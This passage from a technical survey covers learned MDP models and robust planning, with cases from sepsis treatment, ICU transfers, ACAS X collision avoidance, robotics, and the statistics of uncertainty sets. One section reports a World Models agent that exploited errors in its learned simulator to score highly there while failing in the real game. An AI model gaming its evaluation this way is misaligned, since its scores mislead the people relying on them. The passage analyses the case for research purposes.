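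The model also ended stays too early. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues had defended its accuracy by simulating 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47% against 22.5% in the data, and the average length was 14.51 steps against 14.42. This agreement is almost automatic. Let $n(s)$ be the number of recorded visits to state $s$, $n_0(s)$ the number of stays that began there, and $\hat{P}(s \mid s')$ the share of visits to $s'$ that led to $s$. Every visit is either a start or an arrival, so

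$$n(s) = n_0(s) + \sum_{s'} n(s')\,\hat{P}(s \mid s').$$

Simulated stays that start in the same proportions as the recorded stays and follow the same transition shares satisfy the same equations. Their average length and mortality must therefore match the records, apart from small effects of the excluded transitions, even if the Markov assumption is badly wrong.

Ji and colleagues instead compared the whole distribution of lengths of stay. The recorded distribution was bell-shaped, while the simulated one declined steadily from the first step, so too many simulated patients left within hours. Data preparation was part of the cause. The code cut every stay at 20 steps and added an artificial transition to survival or death, as if the patient had left then. The states did not record how long a patient had been in intensive care, so the model spread these artificial endings over all earlier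 steps. The ten-metre corridor treated as one state has the same defect.

The four-hour steps also caused problems. Vasopressors act within minutes, so a patient's blood pressure can fall, respond to the drug and recover within one step. Jeter and colleagues warned that the record then shows normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, so the model can learn that treating normal pressure is beneficial. Ji and colleagues found that 52.8% of simulated stays ending in discharge and survival ended with the patient on a vasopressor, which doctors would consider implausible. The figure for the corresponding recorded stays was 4.9%.

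The states omitted other information entirely, including one patient's advanced lung cancer. That patient died after the family and doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment, but survived for at least 90 days in all five simulations of the AI Clinician's policy. The policy was also sensitive to how the data were grouped into states. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated a 100-group clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies chose the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time.

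### Sepsis policies in 2025 and 2026

Komorowski and colleagues stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and far from ready for clinical use. British researchers then planned two stages of hospital testing. In the first, described in the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the software runs on live records but the doctors on duty do not see its advice. In the second, described in Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, it runs at the bedside in four intensive care units. Both stages test whether the software works reliably and whether doctors accept it, but showing that it saves lives would take a randomised trial.

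Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. In a more recent and narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin, with one-hour steps and only two actions. They then evaluated the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. The odds of death were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%).

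Those who received the recommended treatment may have differed in ways that the records omit, such as the source of the infection. The study therefore reports an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. Death was common, so the standard calculation converts the odds ratio of 0.81 to a risk ratio of about $\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$. With $r = 1/0.9$,

$$E = r + \sqrt{r(r-1)} \approx 1.46.$$

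A hidden factor could account for the whole association if it raised both the likelihood of treatment that differed from the rule and the risk of death by 46%. Applying the same formula to the weaker end of the confidence interval gives 27%, so a factor that raised both by that much could make the result statistically insignificant. Something as important as the source of an infection could plausibly have an effect that large.

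The result also depended on how the researchers set up the problem. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when every component of the reward had the same weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 reduced the association to 9%, with an interval consistent with no effect. Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule prospectively, and they call for randomised trials.

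Researchers continue to derive such policies from past records. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used a pessimistic learning method to choose steroid doses and validated the policy on a second database. Pessimism helps with actions that have rarely been tried, but it cannot supply a diagnosis missing from the records or correct the goal. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that models are biased towards more aggressive treatment because historical data represent sepsis as reversible, although for some frail patients it is part of dying. The patient with lung cancer fits this description.

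### A robust model for intensive care transfers

Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille note in *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) that robust MDPs have had some use in health care. In one application, using a robust MDP changed the recommendation. In *Robustness of Proactive Intensive Care Unit Transfer Policies* (2023), Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues studied when a hospital should move a patient from an ordinary ward to intensive care before an emergency forces it to. The states in their model were levels of severity, and they estimated the transition probabilities from the records of 21 hospitals in Northern California.

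Under fairly general assumptions, the best policy is to transfer every patient above a certain severity, as long as beds are available. The robust policy, which plans for the worst transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, has the same form. Its severity threshold is lower, so it transfers more patients.

Suppose a patient left on the ward has a sudden crisis with probability $p$, and has a 60% chance of survival after a crisis and 99% otherwise. Immediate transfer gives a 95% chance of survival. If the estimate of $p$ is 8%, waiting gives a $0.99 - 0.39 \times 0.08$, or 95.9%, chance of survival, so the patient stays on the ward. If values of $p$ up to 12% are plausible given the data, the worst case for waiting is 94.3%, so the robust policy is to transfer the patient.

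A cautious transfer policy intervenes earlier, whereas a pessimistic sepsis policy would tend to avoid rare aggressive doses. Extra transfers also fill beds that other patients may need. Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues found that small changes in the transition probabilities noticeably affected mortality, length of stay and bed occupancy, which supports planning for errors in those estimates. Their evidence comes from simulation based on hospital data, not from a trial of the transfer policy.

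### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Experts hand-wrote the rules for TCAS, the system in use since the 1990s. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advice in a table computed from an MDP. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) describe the method in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*.

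The model's state consists mainly of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are close horizontally, and the advice already in force. The model advances one second at a time and gives the aircraft small random vertical accelerations. Engineers chose a simple distribution for these accelerations that kept the planning problem small enough to solve, rather than estimating them as sampled averages for each state. A near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, carries a large penalty, while alerts and changes of advice carry small ones.

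The planner has to balance late warnings against unnecessary ones. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, and one pilot reacts to an instruction after five seconds, accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity and then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft gains about 460 feet of separation with 25 seconds' warning, but only about 86 feet with ten seconds' warning, which is still a near collision. However, many aircraft that seem to be converging would miss each other anyway, and pilots may come to distrust a system that warns too often.

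Testing used a more detailed statistical model of encounters, which Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the developer of the logic, had fitted to recorded radar tracks. This model includes features that the planning model leaves out, such as turns and the related movements of two aircraft under air traffic control. In large numbers of simulated encounters, the optimised logic produced fewer near collisions and fewer alerts than TCAS.

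This was a much stronger test than simulating the planning model again, because the policy could not benefit from errors found only in that model. The test became less independent as engineers repeatedly adjusted the costs after seeing simulation results, just as a validation sample does when it is reused. Random simulation can also miss rare failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) therefore used a search algorithm to look for the most likely ways a simulated encounter could end in a near collision, and found several kinds.

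In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) used formal verification to check whether the ACAS X table's advice was safe across a continuous range of situations. They modelled the motion of the aircraft with differential equations and proved, for each instruction, which starting positions and speeds avoid a near collision, provided that the pilot complies and the other aircraft keeps to the assumed motion. When they compared these safe regions with a development version of the table, they found situations that fell outside the safe region for the instruction the table gave.

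Such a conflict does not always mean a collision, since the system can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. It still gives the developers a precise case to examine, which an average over simulated encounters may hide. But the proof does not cover an aircraft that breaks its assumptions.

Researchers compressed the large table for unmanned aircraft into 45 small neural networks. These networks only approximate the original advice, so they needed separate checks; good simulation results for the table could not rule out faults in the networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several safety properties of the networks and found an input for which one desired property failed.

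### Learning to control a robot from seconds of data

PILCO is a method for learning robot controllers from very little experience, which Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen describe in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015). Its model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a mean prediction and a variance. The variance grows in regions far from the data. The learning cycle has four steps:

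1. Run the robot briefly and record its motion.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the data so far.
3. Predict a probability distribution over the robot's future states and adjust the controller to lower the expected cost.
4. Run the new controller and add the results to the data.

In a standard test, a motor pushes a cart along a track to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. PILCO learned to do this on a real machine from less than 20 seconds of motion. Deisenroth and colleagues found that the full method learned the task in about 95% of attempts, while a version that used only the mean predictions never learned it.

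Long simulations often leave the region covered by the data, where the mean prediction becomes essentially arbitrary. The version that uses only the mean treats it as certain. PILCO's cost function adds to the difficulty. For a distance $d$ from the target, measured in units of the cost function's width, the cost is $1 - e^{-d^2/2}$. If the prediction has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in the same units, the expected cost is

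$$1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2(1+\sigma^2)}\right).$$

At $d = 5$ and $\sigma = 0$, the cost is almost exactly 1 and hardly changes with the controller, so the optimiser has almost no slope to follow. With $\sigma = 2$, the expected cost is 0.96 and its slope is about 2,000 times steeper. Uncertainty far from the target therefore favours exploration. At the target, the same uncertainty raises the expected cost from 0 to 0.55, which discourages exploration and favours motions that the model can predict well.

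Although PILCO succeeded, it may underestimate uncertainty where a robot suddenly makes contact with an object, because its Gaussian process assumes that the system responds smoothly. It also optimises average cost rather than planning for the worst plausible model.

### Policies that exploit a learned simulator

A policy can also exploit errors in a learned simulator. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a neural network that imitated a video game. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In an early version, it found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, which did not work in the real game.

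Ha and Schmidhuber then varied a "temperature" setting that controls how random the learned simulator is:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent was almost perfect in the simulator but did slightly worse in the real game than random moves, which scored 210. Raising the temperature made the simulator more random, so the loophole became unreliable and the agent had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the simulated task harder than the real one. Testing in the real game identified the best setting, since ranking the settings by simulator score gave nearly the reverse of their order in the real game.

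Newer simulators generate realistic video of a robot's surroundings, but their errors still depend on the policy being tested. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their simulator tended to underestimate policies whose actions resembled its training data and overestimate those whose actions did not. A planner that searches for high scores in this simulator may therefore favour unfamiliar actions, because their scores tend to be too high.

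The same simulator nevertheless preserved the ranking of the policies. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google's Gemini Robotics team, 2025) used it to predict the relative performance of eight versions of a robot policy, and checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. These policies had been trained elsewhere, so they could not have adapted to the simulator's errors. The good rankings therefore do not show that a policy optimised inside the simulator would perform as well on a real robot as it did in simulation.

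### Small samples, omitted variables and misleading scores

Small samples explain why the AI Clinician could prefer a treatment given to six patients, and they were the main reason PILCO failed when it used only mean predictions. More trials of the relevant actions would reduce both problems.

Omitted variables explain the optimistic forecast for the patient with lung cancer, and they remain the main reason to doubt the vasopressin rule. They also contributed to the early discharges, because the states left out time already spent in intensive care. The other cause was that the code recorded endings that had not happened. More records in the same format would make the estimates more precise but would not remove these errors.

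Faulty evaluation made untreated patients look like evidence for withholding drugs and let the sepsis policy's score depend on a few short stays. It also gave the game-playing agent a nearly perfect score for a strategy that failed in the real game. ACAS X also used a simple planning model, but its developers checked the policy against a separate model built from radar data, and outside researchers then used mathematical proofs to find remaining conflicts.

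## How are data turned into a set of plausible models?

The AI Clinician's model contained a 100% survival rate for a treatment that six patients had received, and handled it exactly like a rate based on 161 patients. To account for this difference in sample size, the analyst replaces each sampled average with a range of probabilities that could plausibly have produced the counts. Together the ranges form an uncertainty set, and the MDP becomes a robust MDP. If each transition probability has its own lower and upper bound, the robust MDP is called an interval MDP.

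### From counts to intervals

The simplest range comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its true mean. For an allowed error probability $\delta$ and $N$ trials of an action, the true transition probability lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the sampled average with probability at least $1-\delta$. This is a PAC guarantee. The probability refers to the random data, so with $\delta = 0.05$, at least 95% of datasets would give an interval that contains the truth.

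The formula depends on the number of trials but ignores how many of them failed. It has to hold for every true probability, including 0.5, where averages vary most, so it is much too wide for rare events. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. If an outcome occurred $x$ times in $N$ trials, the upper limit is the probability at which $x$ or fewer occurrences would have a chance of exactly $\delta/2$. The lower limit is the probability at which $x$ or more would have that chance. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* writes the interval as

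$$\left[\,B\!\left(\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, x,\, N-x+1\right),\; B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\delta}{2};\, x+1,\, N-x\right)\right],$$

where $B(\alpha; u, v)$ is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters $u$ and $v$ has probability $\alpha$. The lower limit is 0 if $x = 0$, and the upper limit is 1 if $x = N$. At 95% confidence, the two methods give these ranges for a failure rate:

| Failures and trials | Hoeffding | Clopper–Pearson |
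|---|---|---|
| 30 in 1,000 (route A) | 0 to 7.3% | 2.0% to 4.3% |
| 0 in 20 (route B) | 0 to 30.4% | 0 to 16.8% |
| 0 in 10,000 | 0 to 1.36% | 0 to 0.037% |

An analyst using Hoeffding's inequality needs at least 1.8 million trials to show that a failure rate is below 0.1%. With the exact interval, about 3,700 trials are enough if none of them fails.

Hoeffding's inequality was the usual choice in statistical model checking, a branch of formal verification that estimates a system's properties from simulated runs. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) replaced it with methods that give tighter confidence intervals, and used what was already known about each model's structure. These changes together cut the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude, with almost no extra computing time.

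Choosing between the two routes requires only an upper bound on each failure rate, so the whole 5% error probability can go on that side. The bound is then 4.0% for route A and 13.9% for route B. In the worst case, route A succeeds 96% of the time and route B 86%, so the robust policy takes route A, whereas the plug-in policy took route B. The pessimistic planner described earlier used Hoeffding's inequality and would have kept choosing route A until route B had about 370 crossings without a failure. Exact intervals at the same confidence level reduce this to about 100.

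### Making every interval hold at once

A model with 1,000 unknown transitions has 1,000 intervals. If each has a 5% chance of excluding the true probability, about 50 of them may be wrong, and a planner could easily choose a policy that relies on one of them. The standard remedy is to use the union bound, by which the probability that at least one interval fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. To keep the total at $\delta$, the analyst gives the interval for each of the $m$ unknown transitions a failure probability of $\delta/m$.

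For 95% overall confidence across 1,000 transitions, each interval can have at most a 0.00005 probability of missing the true value. Hoeffding's half-width is then 0.23 with 100 trials per action and 0.023 with 10,000. With 100 trials, an interval for a single transition at 95% confidence would have a half-width of 0.14, so covering 1,000 transitions less than doubles the width. Covering a million raises the half-width only to 0.30, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of transitions.

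The analyst must divide the error probability, not the interval width, by the number of transitions. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that divides the half-width instead. This may be a slip of notation, because the paper uses $\delta$ for the half-width and another symbol for the error probability. Taken literally, the formula would shrink the half-width in this example from 0.14 to 0.00014, and almost every interval would miss the true probability.

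*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) divides the error probability only among transitions whose outcome is uncertain. If an action has just two possible outcomes, the interval for one outcome's probability also determines the interval for the other, so the second needs no separate share.

When all the intervals hold, the true model lies in the uncertainty set, and no policy can do worse in reality than in the worst model of the set. This is true of every policy at once, including one chosen after looking at the data, so the worst-case value is a valid forecast without a separate validation sample. The optimizer's curse can make it too optimistic only in the 5% of datasets where some interval fails. In the earlier example with ten extra routes, a record of 20 crossings without a failure misled the plug-in planner in 73% of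 datasets. With exact bounds that hold for all eleven routes at once, the upper bound on the failure rate after such a record is 23.6%, compared with 4.7% for route A, so the robot stays on route A.

The bounds protect only against sampling error. They all assume independent trials with a fixed probability, so they can fail for the brake whose failure rate depends on the day's humidity.

### Collecting data until the intervals are narrow enough

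Analysts with a simulator often sample, compute the intervals, solve the model, and collect more samples if the result is too imprecise. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that most published versions of this loop use the full error probability in every round. A 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but here the data determine when sampling stops. With enough checks, the sampled average will eventually be further from the true value than the interval allows, and the analyst may stop at that point.

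One repair divides the error probability again, for instance by giving half of it to the first round, a quarter to the second and so on. This is valid but makes the intervals wider than necessary, because successive rounds share most of their data. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals designed to hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. Their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best, partly because it also has a better method for choosing where to sample.

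### Outcomes that never occurred

If the analyst has listed an outcome as a potential next state but it never appears in the data, its probability gets an interval from zero to some positive upper bound. This keeps the outcome possible, whereas a sampled average of zero would rule it out. For an action that nobody has tried, every listed next state gets the interval from 0 to 1.

The lower end of the interval can matter just as much. Suppose a robot waits at an automatic door that has never opened in the log, and the interval for the probability that it opens in any one step runs from 0 to 0.3. In the worst model the door never opens, so the chance of eventually getting through is 0. If the analyst knows that the door can open and raises the lower bound to 0.0001, that chance becomes 1. Many tools make this adjustment for goals without a time limit. It is reasonable if an engineer has inspected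 the door, but observing a closed door, for however long, does not justify it.

Kueffner and colleagues note that when the possible next states are unknown, finite data cannot in general support any guarantee for a goal with no time limit. The usual solution is to assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least some $p_{\min}$. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, an outcome that never occurs in 299 trials can be ruled out at 95% confidence. The assumption has to come from outside the data, and it is hard to defend for a system that might fail once in ten million uses.

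### Other shapes of uncertainty set

Intervals bound each probability separately. Other sets limit how far the whole distribution over next states may be from the sampled one, or use a prior:

| Set | Which distributions it contains | What the analyst must supply | Outcomes never observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Those with every probability inside its own bounds | A list of possible next states | Allowed up to their upper bounds |
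| $L_1$ ball | Those whose absolute differences from the averages add up to at most a radius | A list of possible next states | Allowed up to half the radius |
| Kullback–Leibler ball | Those within a limit on relative entropy | The order of the two distributions, and a radius | Depends on the order |
| Wasserstein ball | Those reachable by moving probability a limited average distance | A distance between states, and a radius | Allowed if close enough to observed ones |
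| Bayesian credible set | Those in a region with, say, 95% of the posterior probability | A prior | Allowed if the prior allows them |

For an action with $k$ possible next states, *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* gives the radius of the $L_1$ ball as

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\left[\ln(2^k - 2) - \ln \delta\right]}{N}}.$$

With ten next states, 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, the radius is 0.14. The worst model can then assign a probability of up to 7% to a failure that never occurred in the trials, while exact intervals covering the same ten outcomes allow only 0.6%. With 100 next states, these limits rise to 19% and 0.8%.

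The $L_1$ ball works better when many moderate errors could add up. Suppose the ten next states are equally common in the log, and five are good and five bad. In the worst model allowed by exact intervals, about 12% of the probability moves from good states to bad ones, because the probabilities can vary independently as long as they sum to one. The $L_1$ ball still limits the shift to 7%. It also needs only one share of the error probability for each state–action pair. Exact intervals are the better default for safety problems, where one rare outcome usually dominates.

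The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, gives different results depending on the order of its arguments. In one order it is

$$D(\hat{P} \,\|\, P) = \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s') \ln \frac{\hat{P}(s')}{P(s')}.$$

This divergence, multiplied by $N$, is the amount by which the log-likelihood falls when $P$ replaces the sampled averages. The ball therefore contains every distribution under which the records are not too improbable. For route B with a true failure rate $q$, the divergence is $-\ln(1-q)$, and a radius of $\ln(20)/20$ gives $q \le 13.9\%$, the same as the exact bound. The reverse divergence, $D(P \,\|\, \hat{P})$, is infinite whenever $P$ gives any probability to an outcome that never occurred in the records. A ball defined by it excludes every such distribution, whatever its radius, so even a robust planner would treat route B as perfectly safe. Ellipsoidal sets, which Schnitzer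 and colleagues also consider, can come from a quadratic approximation of the log-likelihood.

A Wasserstein ball uses the distance between states. Suppose a robot has always stopped within a few centimetres of a mark, with a drop 50 cm further on. A radius of 1 cm allows 2% of the probability to move 50 cm and go over the edge, but only 0.2% to move 5 metres. A Wasserstein ball suits positions and speeds, where small disturbances are more plausible than large ones. It is harder to justify for states such as "sensor working" and "sensor broken", which have no natural distance between them.

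To build a Bayesian credible set, analysts commonly start with a Dirichlet prior, which has one parameter for each possible next state, and add the observed counts to those parameters. A uniform prior gives route B a 95% upper bound of 13.3%, and the Jeffreys prior gives 9.0%. The 95% is a degree of belief that depends on the prior. If the prior is badly wrong, such sets can miss the true probabilities much more than 5% of the time. Analysts can also shape a Bayesian set around the decision it will support, which makes it less conservative.

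### Intervals that respond to conflicting data

Suilen and colleagues wanted a method that could stop at any time with a usable robust policy and recover if early data were misleading. Their linearly updating intervals have two "strengths", a lower one $\underline{n}$ and a higher one $\overline{n}$, which express how many trials the current interval is worth. After $N$ new trials, $k$ of which led to a given next state, each bound $b$ on that state's probability moves to

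$$b' = \frac{n\,b + k}{n + N}.$$

For lower bounds, $n$ is the higher strength if every outcome's share of the new trials is at least its lower bound, and the lower strength otherwise. The same rule applies to upper bounds, except that every outcome's share must be at most its upper bound. Bounds therefore move faster when they conflict with the new data.

Suppose a robot's chance of moving straight ahead has the interval 0.80 to 0.90, its chances of drifting left and right each have the interval 0.05 to 0.30, and the strengths are 20 and 80. If it goes straight in 17 of 20 new trials, drifts left in two and drifts right in one, the data agree with all the bounds, and the first interval narrows to 0.81 to 0.89. If it instead goes straight in only ten trials and drifts five times each way, the data conflict with the lower bound but not the upper bound. The interval becomes 0.65 to 0.82, which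 is lower and wider, as it should be when the evidence is inconsistent. The rule as printed has a limitation when an action has only two outcomes and their intervals mirror each other. Any conflict then involves both bounds, so the interval moves quickly but still narrows.

Suilen and colleagues tested linearly updating intervals on six small benchmarks, repeating each experiment 100 times. They compared them with Hoeffding intervals, point estimates and an adapted version of UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also uses confidence sets. The linearly updating intervals produced an optimal policy first in every benchmark, although Hoeffding intervals did about as well in some. Forecasts based on point estimates often overstated the policy's real performance, while those from the three set-based methods rarely did.

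One benchmark is a betting game with a 20% chance of winning each bet, so the best policy is never to bet. The robust policies never bet, but the policy based on point estimates sometimes did, and took almost 10,000 recorded games to recover. This is probably because the program estimated the chance of winning separately in each situation, starting from a prior centred on 50%. A single win raised the estimate to 53%, enough to make the bet look favourable.

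The method can also follow a system that changes. Suilen and colleagues capped the strengths so that old data never counted for more than a fixed number of trials. They swapped the probabilities of two actions partway through a task, which made the previously best action the worst. Only the linearly updating intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the change, and lower caps made them adapt faster. *Robust and Reliable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Suilen, 2025) presents a later version that adds a sliding window to discard old data altogether.

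Meggendorfer and colleagues note that linearly updating intervals carry no PAC guarantee. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that point estimates, PAC intervals and linearly updating intervals all converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, but only PAC intervals give a guarantee with finite data. Linearly updating intervals are therefore useful for finding a policy quickly, but the analyst needs another method to certify it.

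### Shared parameters

The methods so far estimate each transition probability from that transition's data alone. Engineers often also know that some transitions have the same probability, which lets the analyst pool their counts. For example, if a robot crosses 50 identical floor tiles, its chance of slipping should be the same on each. If it crosses each tile 20 times without a slip, pooling gives 1,000 crossings without a slip, and the 95% upper bound on the chance of slipping falls from 13.9% to 0.3%.

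Schnitzer and colleagues extend this idea in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* to transitions that are related without being identical. One of their examples is a Mars rover that communicates over two unreliable channels. At each position, the chance of successful communication is a known weighted sum of the two unknown reliabilities, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Suppose the data show that

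$$0.6 \le 0.5\,\theta_1 + 0.5\,\theta_2 \le 0.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \le 0.9\,\theta_1 + 0.1\,\theta_2 \le 0.9$$

at two positions. At a third position the chance is $0.7\,\theta_1 + 0.3\,\theta_2$, which is exactly halfway between the other two. It must therefore lie between 0.7 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. The method collects all such inequalities, finds the parameter values that satisfy every one of them, and uses this region to tighten the interval for each transition.

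Schnitzer and colleagues sampled 100,000 runs of each benchmark and calculated bounds on the value of the truly optimal policy at 99.9% confidence. The baseline already pooled identical transitions:

| Benchmark | Range from separate intervals | Range using shared parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, 191,868 states (success probability) | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5,463 states (success probability) | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
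| Betting game, 93,825 states (expected reward) | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

For the rover, the same data that had previously given no guarantee now guaranteed a success rate of almost 49%. The range shrank by at least 45% in every instance. However, the calculation can be slow because it solves two optimisation problems for each distinct formula in the model, and one instance with 185,000 formulas timed out after two hours. A faster version bounds each parameter separately, but it ignores the links between them. In one benchmark, this widened the range from 38–49 to 17–5,422.

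The guarantee holds only if the assumed formulas are correct. The method partly checks this, because wrong formulas can leave no parameter values that satisfy all the inequalities. If the formulas are correct, the region is empty with probability at most 0.1% at the confidence level used here, so an empty region is strong evidence that they are wrong. Wrong formulas can still fit wide intervals, so a non-empty region is only weak evidence that the formulas are correct.

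### Systems made of separate components

In a second kind of structure, the state consists of several components. For example, a network of ten computers, each either working or down, has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ states and, for each administrator action, more than a million possible transitions. If a computer's chance of failing depends only on its own condition and that of two neighbours, each computer can be in eight situations, so there are 80 unknown probabilities for each action. Every step of the network also provides data about all ten computers.

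*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* learns an uncertainty set for each component and combines them. Simply multiplying the bounds can admit models that no component probabilities could produce, and a worst-case planner may plan against one of them. Suppose one component works with probability $p$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and another with probability $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the bounds gives a range of 0.02 to 0.18 for the probability that both work, and 0.14 to 0.54 for the probability that only the first works. These ranges allow a model in which the first probability is 0.18 and the second is 0.14. But 0.18 requires $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$, which makes the second probability $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. The paper excludes many of these impossible models with McCormick envelopes, which are linear inequalities that closely enclose a product.

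In an aircraft collision avoidance benchmark, learning without the component structure took a million simulated runs to certify a given level of performance. Using the structure reduced this to 300,000 runs with component-wise $L_1$ balls, 100,000 with multiplied intervals, and 60,000 with McCormick envelopes. Most of the saving came from using the structure at all, but McCormick envelopes still needed 40% fewer runs than multiplied intervals.

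The components must be independent given the current state and action. For example, two backup brakes that are both sensitive to humidity violate this condition if the state omits the weather. More data would then only narrow the intervals around an incorrect estimate of the risk that both fail.

### When the environment itself varies

If a drone meets different winds on different days, pooling the data from its flights would produce narrow intervals around average conditions. One solution is to learn a model for each day and merge them, so that each transition's interval runs from the lowest probability on any day to the highest. The merged model also allows days that cannot occur, on which the wind blows left at one obstacle and right at the next.

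Rickard and colleagues measured how much merging lowers the success probability that can be certified, using 200 sampled environments whose probabilities were known exactly. In one drone benchmark, the certified probability was only 5.0% with the merged model. It reached 44.4% with their method, which improves a single policy step by step against whichever sampled environment is currently worst. Their method took about a day of computing, compared with three minutes for the merged model. On two versions of a communication protocol, the two methods gave the same result, so merging doesn't always weaken the guarantee.

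In practice the probabilities on each day are unknown too, which adds a second layer of uncertainty. Schnitzer and colleagues handle both layers in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*:

1. Divide the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set.
2. Compute a robust policy from the training set, by any method.
3. For each verification environment, learn an interval MDP from recorded runs and calculate the policy's worst-case value in it.
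4. Take the lowest of these values as the guaranteed performance.
5. Bound the risk that the policy will do worse than this in a new environment.

If each environment's value were known exactly, the risk could be bounded as it is for a clean safety record, with environments in place of trials. With 300 environments, the risk would be at most 1.5% with 99% confidence. Because the values come from learned intervals, a few of them may be wrong, and allowing for this raises the bound to 2.7%.

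For the drone benchmark, the method certified a success probability of 0.710, while the policy's true value in the worst sampled environment was 0.711. The policy fell below the certified level in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments, well within the risk bound of 2.7%. The user can also ignore the worst few sampled environments for a higher performance guarantee at greater risk. Ignoring the five worst raised the risk bound to 5.2%, and the policy fell below the new level in 2.3% of new environments.

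These experiments used Wilson score intervals, which rely on a normal approximation. That approximation can fail for rare events at the extreme confidence levels that a union bound over thousands of transitions requires, so a strict guarantee would need exact intervals.

The experiments used 300 verification environments for the drone, with up to a million simulated flights in each. A real operator might have 20 days of flying. Even if the policy's success rate on each of those days were known perfectly, the risk that a new day would be worse than all of them could be as high as 21% at 99% confidence, and more flights on the same days would not lower it. The guarantee also requires the new day to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so a guarantee based on summer winds does not cover a winter storm.

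## How is a policy computed against the worst plausible model?

Value iteration works on one table of probabilities, but an uncertainty set usually contains infinitely many. Robust planning judges each policy by the worst of them. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the uncertainty set and $V^{\pi}_{P}(s)$ the value of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ if $P$ is the true model. The robust value is

$$\underline{V}(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\, V^{\pi}_{P}(s),$$

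and a robust policy is one that achieves it. Checking every policy against every model is hopeless. With 100 states and two actions there are about $10^{30}$ policies, even without memory or randomisation. The standard methods therefore find the worst case one step at a time.

### A game against nature

Researchers describe this calculation as a game between the planner and an opponent called nature. The planner picks an action, and nature picks the transition probabilities from the uncertainty set that make the planner's result as bad as possible. Nature is only a device for finding the worst case, and using it does not assume that the real environment is hostile. Suilen and colleagues describe how to turn the robust MDP into an actual two-player game by adding a state for each state–action pair, in which nature moves.

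If nature can choose separately for each state and action, the Bellman equation needs only one change:

$$\underline{V}(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, \underline{V}(s') \right\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of plausible distributions over next states. The inner step takes the lowest average over the distributions in this set, instead of the average under a single estimated distribution. The same change applies to a reach-avoid goal.

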